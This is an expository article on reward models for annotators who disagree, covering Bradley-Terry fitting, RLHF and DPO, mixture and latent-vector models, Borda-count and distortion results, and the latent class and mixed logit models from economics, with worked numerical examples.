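# Latent-variable and mixture reward models for annotators who disagree

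## Preference data, the Bradley-Terry model and annotator types

A reward model is a function that scores a language model's possible responses to a prompt. Developers fit it to the choices of annotators, who compare two or more responses to the same prompt and pick the best one. They then train the language model to produce responses that score well. The standard fit assumes that all annotators share one scoring function and that their choices differ only by chance. Latent-variable and mixture reward models drop this assumption. They represent hidden differences between annotators as a few preference types or as positions on a continuous scale, and infer them from the choices alone.

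In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) describe a prompt that asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift. One response discusses the factors to consider in 356 words, while the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person. Some annotators prefer the short answer and others the detailed one, and it is hard to call either group mistaken.

### What a comparison record holds

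The simplest comparison record holds a prompt $x$, the response the annotator chose, $y^+$, and the response the annotator rejected, $y^-$. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines the usual dataset as a collection of these triples. Annotators often supply more than a single binary choice. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes interfaces where annotators rate how much better one response is on a five-point or eight-point scale, though developers often reduce the rating to a binary choice before training. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports that about 40 contractors ranked between four and nine responses at a time for InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human comparisons. A ranking of four responses yields 6 pairs and a ranking of nine yields 36.

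The triple doesn't record who made the choice. Some datasets add a fourth field, an annotator identifier that links each person's choices, and most methods for finding hidden types rely on it. To see why, suppose 60% of annotators like short answers and choose them nine times in ten, while the other 40% like detail and choose short answers one time in ten. If each annotator makes one choice, the short answer wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of the time. Identical annotators who each pick the short answer with probability 0.58 would produce the same figure, so no amount of such data could distinguish the two populations.

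If each annotator makes the same kind of choice twice, 18% of people in the divided population pick one short answer and one detailed one, compared with 49% in the uniform population. An analyst can see this difference only by knowing which two choices came from the same person.

Annotator identifiers are not always necessary. *A density estimation perspective on learning from pairwise human preferences* (2023) reports a toy experiment in which a two-component mixture recovered both annotators' preferences from comparisons without identifiers, provided that the assumed model of annotator behavior was correct. This condition is difficult to check with real people.

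An identifier is also of little use if each person makes only a few choices, because it takes a long record to show whether someone keeps taking the same side. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports that the median annotator completed 26 conversations in the Community Alignment dataset, compared with 6 in the earlier PRISM dataset. Community Alignment also has 2,582 prompts that at least ten people judged, which show how divided people are about a given prompt.

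### The Bradley-Terry model

To get from choices to scores, one needs an assumption about how scores produce choices. Nearly everyone uses the Bradley-Terry model, which, as Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) recount in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, Zermelo introduced in 1929 and Bradley and Terry formalized in 1952. The probability that an annotator prefers response $y_1$ to response $y_2$ is the logistic function of the difference in their rewards:

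$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

If two answers have equal rewards, an annotator is equally likely to pick either one. As the gap in rewards grows, the probability of picking the higher-reward answer approaches one. For example, if the short necklace answer has reward 1.2 and the detailed one has reward 0.2, then under the model an annotator picks the short answer with probability $\sigma(1.2 - 0.2) = \sigma(1) \approx 0.73$.

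Fitting the reward model means choosing $r$ so that the observed choices are as probable as possible. The quantity to maximize is the log-likelihood, a sum over all records in the dataset $D$:

$$\ell(r) = \sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D} \log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big).$$

When the gap is 1, each annotator who picks the short answer adds log 0.73 = −0.31 to the sum, and each one who picks the detailed answer adds −1.31. If seven out of ten annotators pick the short answer, the sum is −6.13. The gap that maximizes the sum is log(7/3) ≈ 0.85, which gives a predicted probability of exactly 0.7 and a sum of −6.11. In practice, $r$ is a language model with an extra layer that outputs a single number, so that the fit on some prompts carries over to others.

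The formula uses only the difference between the two rewards. Adding 5 to the rewards of both necklace answers leaves the gap at 1 and the probability at 0.73. More generally, $r(x,y)$ and $r(x,y) + f(x)$ predict the same choices for any function $f$ of the prompt, because $f(x)$ cancels. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) treat two such rewards as equivalent and show that they also lead to the same trained model. A reward therefore has no natural zero, so the InstructGPT team set one by convention, shifting the scores so that answers written by its own contractors averaged zero.

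The free constant is harmless with a single reward model. With several types of annotator, each type's reward has its own constant, so a score of 2 for one type and 1 for another does not mean that the first type is better off. Any rule that depends on identifying the worst-off type has to account for these constants.

### From comparisons to a policy

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution $\pi(y \mid x)$ over responses $y$ to a prompt $x$. There are two common ways to train a policy from comparisons.

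In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first fit the reward model and then adjust the policy to maximize

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\, r(x,y) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second penalizes distance from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, normally the model as it was before this stage. This distance is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over the new policy's own responses, of the log-ratio of the new probability to the old one. Making a response much more likely than it was therefore adds to the penalty, and $\beta$ sets the penalty's weight. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for including it. First, the reward model is accurate only for responses like those that annotators compared,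 and without the penalty the policy will find others that the model scores too highly. Second, the policy may otherwise converge on a single high-reward answer.

The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\big(r(x,y)/\beta\big),$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities sum to one. Take a reference policy that gives the short and the detailed necklace answer equal chances, and a reward gap of 1. With $\beta = 1$ the new policy gives the short answer 73% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$ it does so more than 99.99% of the time. A mild lean among annotators can thus become near-uniform behavior in the model. (Halpern and colleagues write the penalty with $1/\beta$ in place of $\beta$, so a large value means the opposite in their formulas.)

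Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues proposed, skips the separate reward model. Solve the last equation for the reward and the result is

$$r(x,y) = \beta\,\Big(\log Z(x) + \log\big[\pi^*(y\mid x)\,/\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\big]\Big).$$

The awkward term is $Z(x)$, a sum over every possible response. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it is exactly the kind of constant that cancels in a comparison. Putting this expression into the Bradley-Terry log-likelihood leaves a loss that contains only the policy itself:

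$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)}\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Training on the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, with the largest steps on the pairs that the current policy ranks wrongly. Lambert stresses that DPO still fits a reward, though an implicit one. Like explicit reward modeling, it assumes that all annotators share that reward, and it has the same problems when the data pools annotators who do not.

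### Letting annotators differ

The mixture model keeps Bradley-Terry for each person and gives up the idea that one reward fits all. There are $K$ preference types. Type $k$ has a reward function $r_k$ and a mixture weight $w_k$, its share of the population, and the weights sum to one. The model describes the data as if they arose in two steps: for each annotator, draw a type with probability equal to its weight, then draw all of that annotator's choices from the Bradley-Terry model with that type's reward. If annotator $i$ leaves the set of comparisons $D_i$, the probability of the whole set is

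$$P(D_i) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i} \sigma\big(r_k(x,y^+) - r_k(x,y^-)\big).$$

The product over choices is inside the sum over types because each annotator keeps the same type across all their choices. With $K = 1$, the formula is the ordinary single reward model.

The necklace example has two types, with weights 0.6 and 0.4 and reward gaps of about +2.2 and −2.2 in favor of the short answer, which give the 90% and 10% used above. We can use Bayes' rule to compute a responsibility from an annotator's choices, which is the estimated probability that the annotator belongs to a given type. The responsibility of the short-answer type is 0.6 before any choice. It rises to 0.93 after the annotator chooses the short answer once and 0.99 after they choose it twice, but stays at 0.6 after one short and one detailed choice. In practice the weights and rewards are unknown,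 so the fitting procedure has to estimate them along with the responsibilities.

Some models do not attach the hidden type to the annotator. In *MiCRo* (2025), each preference pair has a hidden category and the weights vary with the prompt, so the same person can be modeled as preferring brevity in gift advice and detail in answers to a medical question. This is more flexible, but the components are no longer annotator types in the sense used here.

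A continuous latent vector is the main alternative to discrete types. Each annotator $i$ has a list of numbers $z_i$, drawn from some distribution $p(z)$ over the population, and a single function $r(x,y,z)$ gives the reward for a person at position $z$. The sum over types becomes an integral:

$$P(D_i) = \int p(z) \prod_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)\in D_i} \sigma\big(r(x,y^+,z) - r(x,y^-,z)\big)\,dz.$$

For the necklace prompt, a single number could describe each annotator, such as the reward gap in favor of the short answer. Someone at 2.2 behaves like the first type and someone at −2.2 like the second, but there can also be people at 0.5, who lean only slightly toward the short answer. A two-type model must assign them to one type or split them between the two. Xu and Jurgens (2026), in *Beyond Consensus*, a survey of annotator disagreement, note that this kind of shared space scales to thousands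 of annotators with few labels each. Discrete types are easier to inspect and count, and a rule that protects the worst-off group requires defined groups.

### Why annotators disagree

Hidden annotator types are only one of at least three causes of conflicting choices, and a table of comparisons does not distinguish between these causes.

The first cause is random error. People misread, tire, or face two answers they find about equally good. In an experiment in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants judged the same pairs of responses again after three days, with their earlier choices hidden. They preferred the same response in 68.0% of 75 comparisons, and in only 17 of the 29 where their first preference had been slight. Ten people is a small sample, but Xu and Jurgens cite a study of four language tasks in which annotators were inconsistent with themselves about 25% of the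 time, not far from the 32% here.

The Bradley-Terry model allows an annotator to choose differently when shown the same pair again. If the reward gap is about 1.4, the annotator picks the higher-reward response with probability 0.8 each time, and so repeats a choice 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) models care explicitly by multiplying the reward gap by the annotator's ability, so that an annotator with zero ability picks either response with equal probability. Only the product of the two affects the choice, so a careless annotator with strong preferences can have the same choice probabilities as a careful one with weak preferences.

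With this much error, raw agreement rates are a poor guide to whether annotator types exist. The InstructGPT contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and those in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) did so 72% of the time. Their tasks differed from the retest, so one cannot subtract these rates from the retest rate, but people who shared a single reward and chose noisily could produce similar rates.

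Mixture models are built to capture disagreement caused by stable differences between people. Zhang and colleagues examined two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair, and found substantive disagreement about the winner in 39% of pairs in the first and 24% in the second. They then sorted samples of these disagreements by hand, allowing more than one cause for each. Differences over length and detail played a part in 38% of the sampled disagreements in the first dataset and 44% in the second. Faults in a response, such as false statements, which annotators may miss or weigh differently, played a part in 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreement reflects individual taste rather than mistakes. That is plausible for the necklace question, but they classified disagreements, not annotators. Determining whether the person who chose the short answer there would do so again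 on the next prompt requires a record of that person's other choices.

Annotators may also read the task differently. Zhang and colleagues attribute 20% and 22% of disagreements to ambiguous prompts. One such prompt asks the model to pretend to be a PostgreSQL server, a database program. In one response the model introduces itself as a server, and in the other it displays a command line and waits. The instructions to annotators can also be ambiguous. An annotator who doesn't prefer long answers may still choose the 356-word one because he takes "helpful" in the guidelines to mean complete. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) treats unclear guidelines as a source of noise that better instructions should fix, and reserves "signal" for disagreement that comes from beliefs and experience. But a misreading may not be random. An annotator who takes "helpful" to mean complete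 will probably do so on every prompt, and a mixture model will then assign him to the type that likes detail.

Experiments could in principle separate the causes of disagreement. Asking the same person again exposes random error, and clearer instructions should remove differences that come from reading the task differently. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* reports that its researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, but on about 95% of those they had discussed. Fixing errors and misreadings may explain some of that gain, but discussion can also persuade people to change their minds. Ordinary preference datasets contain neither repeated questions nor reworded instructions, and Lambert still lists as an open question whether professional annotators follow the preferences in their instructions or their own.

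## What a single reward model learns from people who disagree

A single reward model fitted to a mixed population approximates the average of people's choice probabilities, not the average of their rewards. These two averages can rank the same responses in opposite orders.

### Averaging choices instead of utilities

Take two responses, A and B. For 70% of annotators, A is worth 1 unit of reward more than B. For the other 30%, it is worth 4 units less. The mean difference is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so people are on average better off with B. Under the Bradley-Terry model, an annotator of the larger type picks A with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.731 and one of the smaller type with probability σ(−4) ≈ 0.018. The pooled probability is

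$$0.7 \times 0.731 + 0.3 \times 0.018 \approx 0.517.$$

A single reward model fitted to these choices gives A a lead of log(0.517/0.483) ≈ 0.07 and ranks it first.

The reversal happens because the logistic function flattens at the extremes. An annotator who already picks B 98% of the time can hardly pick it more often, however much stronger the preference becomes. If the minority lost 40 units instead of 4, the mean difference would be −11.3, but the pooled probability would only fall to 0.512 and A would still win. If the KL weight β is small, policy training can turn this slight lead into a policy that almost always produces A.

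More data of the same kind does not help, because identical annotators who each prefer A by 0.07 would produce the same choice frequencies, and for them A really is better. Halpern and colleagues point out that this ambiguity exists even with two responses, unless choice probabilities increase linearly with the reward gap.

The claim that B is better assumes that one unit of reward means the same for everyone. Choice data alone cannot confirm this, because strong preferences and careful choosing can produce the same data.

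### Ranking by Borda count

With more than two responses, the pooled fit follows a known voting rule. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, use the term "hidden context" for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. The annotator's identity is one example. They prove that a Bradley-Terry fit to data with hidden context ranks responses by Borda count, which is the average probability that a response beats the alternatives:

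$$\mathrm{BC}(a) = \frac{1}{|\mathcal{A}|}\sum_{b\in\mathcal{A}} p(a,b).$$

Here $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of responses and $p(a,b)$ is the share of all comparisons between $a$ and $b$ in which annotators choose $a$. The result assumes unlimited data, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a model that can give each response any score, independently of the others.

The proof looks at the optimum, where no change to a single score improves the fit. Setting the derivative of the log-likelihood with respect to $r(a)$ to zero gives

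$$\sum_{c\neq a}\sigma\big(r(a)-r(c)\big) = \sum_{c\neq a} p(a,c).$$

The left side is the number of rivals $a$ should beat according to the model, and the right side is the number it beats in the data. Adding one half to both sides, for a tie between $a$ and itself, turns the left side into $f(r(a))$, where $f(t)=\sum_c \sigma(t-r(c))$ is the same increasing function for every response. A response with a higher observed total must therefore have a higher score. Halpern and colleagues trace the equation back to Zermelo, though he assumed a single Bradley-Terry model had generated the data.

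The Borda count averages a response's win rate over its rivals, so the order of A and B can depend on which other responses annotators compare. Suppose we add a response C that the majority values exactly as much as B and the minority places halfway between A and B. A beats C 54.8% of the time, and B beats C 61.4% of the time. Averaged over both rivals, A wins 53.2% and B wins 54.9%, so the single reward puts B first, even though annotators' preferences between A and B haven't changed. This dependence also makes the fitted rewards sensitive to near-copies of a response, which language models produce in large numbers. Halpern and colleagues describe a weighted loss that reduces this sensitivity by giving less weight to responses that have many similar ones.

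Some developers replace split judgments with the majority's label before fitting. According to Halpern and colleagues, the fitted model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks each response by how many rivals it beats in a majority vote. In the three-response example, A beats both rivals, so majority labels would return it to first place.

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that, when hidden context includes everything that affects a choice, the Borda count equals a response's average percentile rank across annotators, with each annotator ranking responses on their own scale. A first choice that an annotator desperately needs therefore counts no more than one they only slightly prefer to the alternatives. They illustrate this with a college-admissions assistant whose users are mostly from high-income families. Most users would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid program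 for low-income students, so training on their choices makes the assistant mention it less. Some low-income students then miss information they need to afford college, in exchange for a small convenience to the majority.

They test the theorem on a synthetic problem where each response is a number $a$ between 0 and 1. Below 0.8, everyone's utility is $a$. From 0.8 upward, utility is $2a$ for half the population and 0 for the other half, so the mean is still $a$. Half the population puts a response at 0.9 at the bottom, so its Borda count is 0.5, the same as for a response at 0.4. The fitted scores closely followed the Borda count and differed from mean utility.

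Underweighting strong preferences is not always a defect, since catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous, as Siththaranjan and colleagues note. They also prove that no deterministic method can recover the order of mean utilities from such comparisons in every case, so the problem is not specific to the Bradley-Terry fit.

Actual reward models also violate the condition that each response's score can be set independently, because all scores depend on shared parameters. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof by Ge and colleagues that a reward linear in fixed features can rank one response above another even when every annotator prefers the second, which cannot happen with independent scores. A trained reward model may therefore approximate even the Borda ranking poorly.

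### How much one type can lose

*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) derives a lower bound on how much a particular type loses under a single reward. It measures the diversity of two types by the total variation distance between their choice probabilities. For a single pair of responses, this is the difference between the two types' probabilities of picking A. In the running example, it is 0.731 − 0.018 = 0.713.

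Their Lemma 1 concerns the reward model. It assumes a linear reward $r(x,y)=\langle\phi,\psi(x,y)\rangle$, where $\psi$ is a fixed list of features with length at most $D$ and $\phi$ is the list of weights to fit. Write $\phi^*$ for the pooled weights, $\phi_u$ for the weights that describe type $u$, and $w_u$ for that type's share of the population. Then

$$\|\phi^*-\phi_u\| \;\ge\; \frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{4D}, \qquad \epsilon = \mathrm{TV}(p_u,p_j)-\max_{k\neq u}\mathrm{TV}(p_k,p_j).$$

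The quantity $\epsilon$ is how much farther type $u$ is from some type $j$ than any other type is. With two types, it is the distance between them. The bound applies only when $\epsilon$ is positive, so it may not apply to a type that lies between the others.

The pooled probabilities are a weighted average of the types' probabilities, so type $j$ is no farther from the pool than the weighted average of its distances to all types. By the triangle inequality, type $u$ must be at least $\epsilon(1-w_u)$ from the pool. A change in the weights moves a choice probability by at most $4D$ times the size of the change, so a lower bound on the distance between probabilities gives a lower bound on the distance between weights.

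In the running example, $\epsilon(1-w_u)$ for the minority is 0.713 × 0.7 = 0.499, which is the difference between 0.517 and 0.018. If A and B have feature values of +½ and −½, then $\phi$ is the reward gap and $D$ is ½. The lemma's lower bound on the mismatch is 0.25, and the actual mismatch is 4.07.

Theorem 1 carries the result over to the policy. The alignment gap of type $u$ is its regret, with the KL penalty counted in the objective, and the theorem states

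$$\text{Align-Gap} \;\ge\; \frac{\lambda_\psi}{64\,\beta^2 L_\pi}\cdot\frac{\epsilon\,(1-w_u)}{D^2},$$

where $\lambda_\psi$ is the smallest eigenvalue of the feature matrix and $L_\pi$ depends on how small the policy's probabilities can get.

Both results assume that one Bradley-Terry model can reproduce the pooled probabilities exactly. It always can with two responses, but it usually cannot with three, because Bradley-Terry log-odds have to add up. In the example with C, the log-odds are 0.07 for A over B and 0.47 for B over C, so A should beat C 63% of the time. The pooled figure is 54.8%, and no set of three scores matches all three win rates. Pooled preferences can even form a cycle. If three equally large types rank the responses ABC, BCA and CAB and always choose by their ranking, then A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, each two times in three. The single reward model gives all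 three responses the same score and predicts 50% for every pair. In such cases the fitted model is only the closest approximation to the pool, and the weighted-average step in the proof no longer follows.

Separately, the proof of Theorem 1 bounds the alignment gap by the square of $\|\phi^*-\phi_u\|$ but then inserts the bound from Lemma 1 without squaring $\epsilon(1-w_u)$. Squaring it lowers the bound for the minority in the example from 0.499 to 0.249. An earlier step also omits the difference between the two policies' normalizing terms, $\log Z(x)$, so the exact constants are unreliable.

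The qualitative conclusion does not depend on this proof. Substituting the formula for the best policy into the objective shows that, on a given prompt, a type's alignment gap under any policy $\pi$ equals $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_u)$, where $\pi_u$ is the best policy for that type. The gap is zero only if the two policies match. In the running example, with β = 1 and a reference policy that gives A and B equal chances, the single reward leads to an alignment gap of 1.39 for the minority and 0.10 for the majority.

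Theorem 1, which Chakraborty and colleagues call an impossibility result, gives a lower bound on one type's loss. It does not show that a single reward serves most people badly or does badly on average. The exact formula also applies to any shared policy, however developers train it. If two types have different best policies, no single policy can be optimal for both, even with a separate reward model for each type. But separate reward models let developers choose how to divide the loss between the types.

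Chakraborty and colleagues also measured the effect on reward models, using GPT-4 to simulate two types of annotators. One type preferred answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other preferred answers only a PhD student in the field could follow. They fitted a single reward model to mixtures of the two types and tested its accuracy on each type. The last column below is the average of the two accuracies, weighted by each type's share of the training data.

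| Majority to minority | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.689 |

As the ratio of majority to minority goes from 1:1 to 10:1, minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, below the 0.5 expected from guessing, while majority accuracy rises only from 0.668 to 0.716. Most of the fall comes between 1:1 and 2:1, when the minority is still a third of the data. Chakraborty and colleagues report a total that averages the two types equally, and it drops from 0.686 to 0.568. If the types are instead weighted by their share of the data, accuracy is almost the same at 10:1 as at 1:1, so a developer who tests on the same mixture used for training would see little sign of a problem.

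The simulated types are more sharply divided than most real annotators, but even they seem to agree on many answers. If both types judged the same test pairs and always disagreed, the reward model's accuracies on the two types would sum to 1. At 1:1 they sum to 1.372, so if the test pairs were the same, the types agreed on at least 37% of them.

A type can lose out even when nobody opposes its preference. In a smaller experiment with film reviews, Chakraborty and colleagues simulated an 80% majority that wanted positive reviews and a 20% minority that wanted short ones. Neither type cared about the other's criterion, so a short positive review would have suited everyone, but the policy trained on a single reward wrote long positive reviews. Averaging the two types' preferences may explain this. If people choose at random when they are indifferent, positive reviews win 90% of comparisons and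 short ones win 60%. These rates correspond to reward gaps of about 2.2 and 0.4, so the incentive to be brief is less than a fifth as strong as the incentive to be positive.

### Distortion and average satisfaction

Losses to a minority might be acceptable if people were still well served on average. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, examine whether they are. They define the distortion of a training method as

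$$\text{distortion} = \sup \frac{\text{average utility of the best permitted policy}}{\text{average utility of the policy the method produces}},$$

where the supremum is over populations, reference policies and KL limits, and the method has unlimited comparisons. A distortion of 1 would mean that nothing is ever lost. They scale each person's utilities to lie between 0 and 1 and let people choose by the Bradley-Terry model with probability $\sigma(\kappa(u(x)-u(y)))$. The number κ is how sharply choices respond to utility. (Gölz and colleagues call it β, the letter used above for the KL weight.)

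The bounds depend on how far the logistic curve bends between a gap of 0 and a gap of 1. That bend is captured by

$$g(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}},$$

which is 1.08 at κ = 1, 2.53 at κ = 5 and about κ/2 when κ is large.

| Method | Distortion without a KL limit | Distortion with a KL limit |
|---|---|---|
| Any method, one comparison per person | at least g(κ) | at least g(κ) |
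| Nash learning | g(κ) | g(κ) |
| RLHF and DPO | at most g(κ)²; at least about κ when κ is large | can grow exponentially in κ |

Nash learning uses the pairwise win rates directly, instead of a single score, to look for a policy that no other permitted policy beats on average. At κ = 5, it guarantees at least 39% of the best achievable average utility. Without a KL limit, the guarantee for a single reward is 16%. These are worst-case lower bounds, and the results for a typical population may be far better.

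The first row holds because very different populations can produce identical comparisons. Suppose κ = 5 and 2.5% of people have utility 1 for a special response and 0 for everything else. The rest have utility 0 for the special response and 0.01 for everything else. Every response beats every other about half the time, so the data can't be used to identify the special response, even though its average utility is about 2.5 times that of any other.

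The exponential loss under RLHF comes from a mismatch between the responses people compared and those the policy can produce. Gölz and colleagues construct a case with three responses, where nearly all comparisons involve a popular response $c$ that the reference policy almost never gives. The KL limit keeps $c$ out of reach, which leaves the policy with $a$ and $b$. Most people get some value from $a$, while a tiny minority loves $b$. A single reward cannot match all three win rates, so it fits the rarely compared pair $a$ and $b$ poorly and ranks $b$ higher. The policy's average utility is then exponentially lower than it could have been. Gölz and colleagues leave open whether the loss can be this bad when the compared responses come from the reference policy, as they often do in practice.

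Distortion is a ratio, so it depends on where each person's utility scale has its zero. The running example fits the framework with κ = 4. If each annotator's worse response has utility 0, then A has utility 0.25 for the majority and B has utility 1 for the minority. The average utilities are 0.175 for A and 0.3 for B, so choosing A gives a ratio of 1.71. If the majority instead has utility 1 for A and 0.75 for B, every choice probability stays the same but the ratio falls to 1.18.

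Nash learning does not fix the running example. A wins 51.7% of comparisons, so no policy beats always giving A, which is also optimal under the single reward. Nash learning has an advantage only when there are three or more responses. Another option is to collect several comparisons from each person. Gölz and colleagues extend their lower bound to RLHF and Nash learning in that setting, but note that a more elaborate method could use the correlations within a person's choices, which mixture models rely on.

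### When one reward is enough

The case for a single reward is that people often agree. Halpern and colleagues note that single-reward methods have worked well on tasks where evaluators largely agree. Zhang and colleagues found no substantive disagreement on most pairs in the two datasets they examined.

Theory partly supports this. If every type ranks the responses in the same order, even if some feel more strongly than others, that order is also the Borda order, and a reward model with free scores recovers it. Even when people disagree about the ranking, Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted order matches the order of mean utilities if people's deviations from the mean are independent and follow the same distribution for every response, under a mild condition on that distribution. Broad scatter in taste may roughly satisfy these conditions, but the Pell Grant example does not,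 because one response divides people far more than the others.

Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, bound the loss when agreement is only partial. Let Res be the average utility people would gain if each got their own favorite response instead of the best shared policy. With enough data, a policy trained by Nash learning loses at most $(g(\kappa)-1)\,\mathrm{Res}$ of average utility. If Res is 0.02 and κ is 5, that is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1. The guarantee does not cover a single reward model. It also weakens if the KL limit rules out the shared favorite, because Res then becomes large. In the exponential case above, nearly everyone's favorite was $c$, but their agreement did not help because the policy could not produce $c$.

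Brodkey and colleagues also simulated one comparison per person from people's ratings of four coffees. Nash learning gave everyone the same mix of coffees and had an average worst-group distortion of 1.28. When the policy could depend on groups known in advance, the average fell to 1.08. The gain was modest and required group labels that most preference datasets lack.

The amount of agreement needed also depends on whose loss matters. Suppose a choice like the one between A and B arises on one prompt in twenty, and everyone agrees on the rest. Ranking A first then gives the population an average loss of only 0.025 units per prompt, but the minority still loses 4 units each time such a choice arises.

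## Latent class and mixed logit models in economics

Long before anyone trained a reward model, economists wanted to predict what people would buy or how they would travel. Their data pooled choices made by people with different tastes. The two models they settled on, the latent class logit and the mixed logit, have the same form as the mixture and latent-vector reward models defined earlier.

### Random utility and the red bus

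In a random utility model, a person picks the option with the highest utility, and the analyst sees only part of what goes into it:

$$U_j = a\cdot x_j + \varepsilon_j.$$

Here $x_j$ is a list of option $j$'s attributes, such as price and travel time, and $a$ is a list of weights on them, which are the person's tastes. The term $\varepsilon_j$ covers everything else. If these terms are independent draws from an extreme-value distribution (a bell shape with a long right tail), the probability of choosing option $i$ is the logit formula:

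$$L(i;a) = \frac{e^{a\cdot x_i}}{\sum_j e^{a\cdot x_j}}.$$

With two options, only the difference between the error terms matters, and Rodríguez notes that this difference follows a logistic distribution. The formula then becomes the Bradley-Terry model with reward $a\cdot x$.

The plain logit gives everyone the same $a$, so it poorly predicts what people switch to when the options change. Under the formula, the odds of choosing option $i$ over option $j$ are $e^{a\cdot x_i - a\cdot x_j}$, whatever other options are available. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives (IIA).

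Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a blue bus, and the bus company adds a red bus that is otherwise identical. The logit model keeps the odds between car and blue bus at one to one and gives the red bus the same share as the blue one, so each option gets a third. This is implausible because few drivers would switch to a bus because of its color. Bierlaire, in *Nested logit*, contrasts this car share of 1/3 with the 1/2 that results when the two buses count as one option.

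Allowing for differences in taste removes most of the error. If half the commuters value the car 3 units above a bus and the other half value a bus 3 units above the car, the car's overall share is still 50% at first. After the red bus arrives, the car's share is 91% in the first group and 2% in the second, or 47% overall. IIA holds within each group but not for the town as a whole, because most of the red bus's passengers come from the group that already favored the bus.

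### Two ways to describe a spread of tastes

The latent class logit has $K$ taste vectors $a_1,\dots,a_K$ with population shares $w_1,\dots,w_K$. As in the mixture reward model, the probability of person $n$'s choices $i_1,\dots,i_T$ is a weighted sum of products, $P_n = \sum_k w_k \prod_t L_t(i_t;a_k)$, but each choice can be among more than two options. The mixed logit replaces the list of vectors with a continuous distribution $g(a\mid\theta)$, where $\theta$ might be the mean and covariance of a normal distribution:

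$$P_n(\theta) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} L_t(i_t;a)\; g(a\mid\theta)\,da.$$

*Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response* (McFadden and Train, 2000) traces the mixed logit to two papers from 1980 and treats the latent class logit as the special case where the mixing distribution $g$ is supported on finitely many points.

To fit a latent class logit, the analyst fixes $K$ and searches for the shares and taste vectors that maximize the sum of $\log P_n$ over people, using gradient-based optimization or expectation-maximization. The search can stop at a local maximum, which *A Dirichlet Process Mixture Model of Discrete Choice* (Krueger, Vij and Rashidi, 2018) describes as a common problem in large models. Vij and Krueger (2017), in *Random taste heterogeneity in discrete choice models*, report that most applications use three or four classes and that the largest number they knew of was thirty.

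The mixed logit's integral usually has no closed form, so analysts approximate it by simulation:

1. Choose a shape for $g$, such as a normal distribution, and starting values for its mean $m$ and spread $\Lambda$.
2. For each person, draw $R$ standard normal vectors $\zeta_1,\dots,\zeta_R$ and store them. Turn each into a taste vector $a_r = m + \Lambda\zeta_r$.
3. For each $a_r$, compute the logit probability of every choice the person made, and multiply these together.
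4. Average the $R$ products. This is the simulated probability of the person's record.
5. Sum the logs of these averages over all people, adjust $m$ and $\Lambda$ to raise the sum, and recompute the taste vectors from the stored $\zeta_r$.

If an annotator chose the short necklace answer twice and three draws of the reward gap are 2, 0 and −2, the probabilities of one short choice are 0.88, 0.5 and 0.12. The probabilities of both choices are the squares of these, 0.776, 0.25 and 0.014, and the simulated probability of the record is their average, 0.347.

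Storing the draws keeps the objective smooth. With fresh draws at each round, the sum would vary randomly, and the search could select a worse $\theta$ because of a lucky draw. The average in step 4 is unbiased, but its logarithm is too low on average. McFadden and Train report that this bias becomes negligible in large samples if $R$ grows faster than the square root of the number of people, and advise using considerably more draws than that in samples of moderate size. Evenly spaced points called Halton sequences give smaller errors than the same number of random draws.

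### How general the mixed logit is

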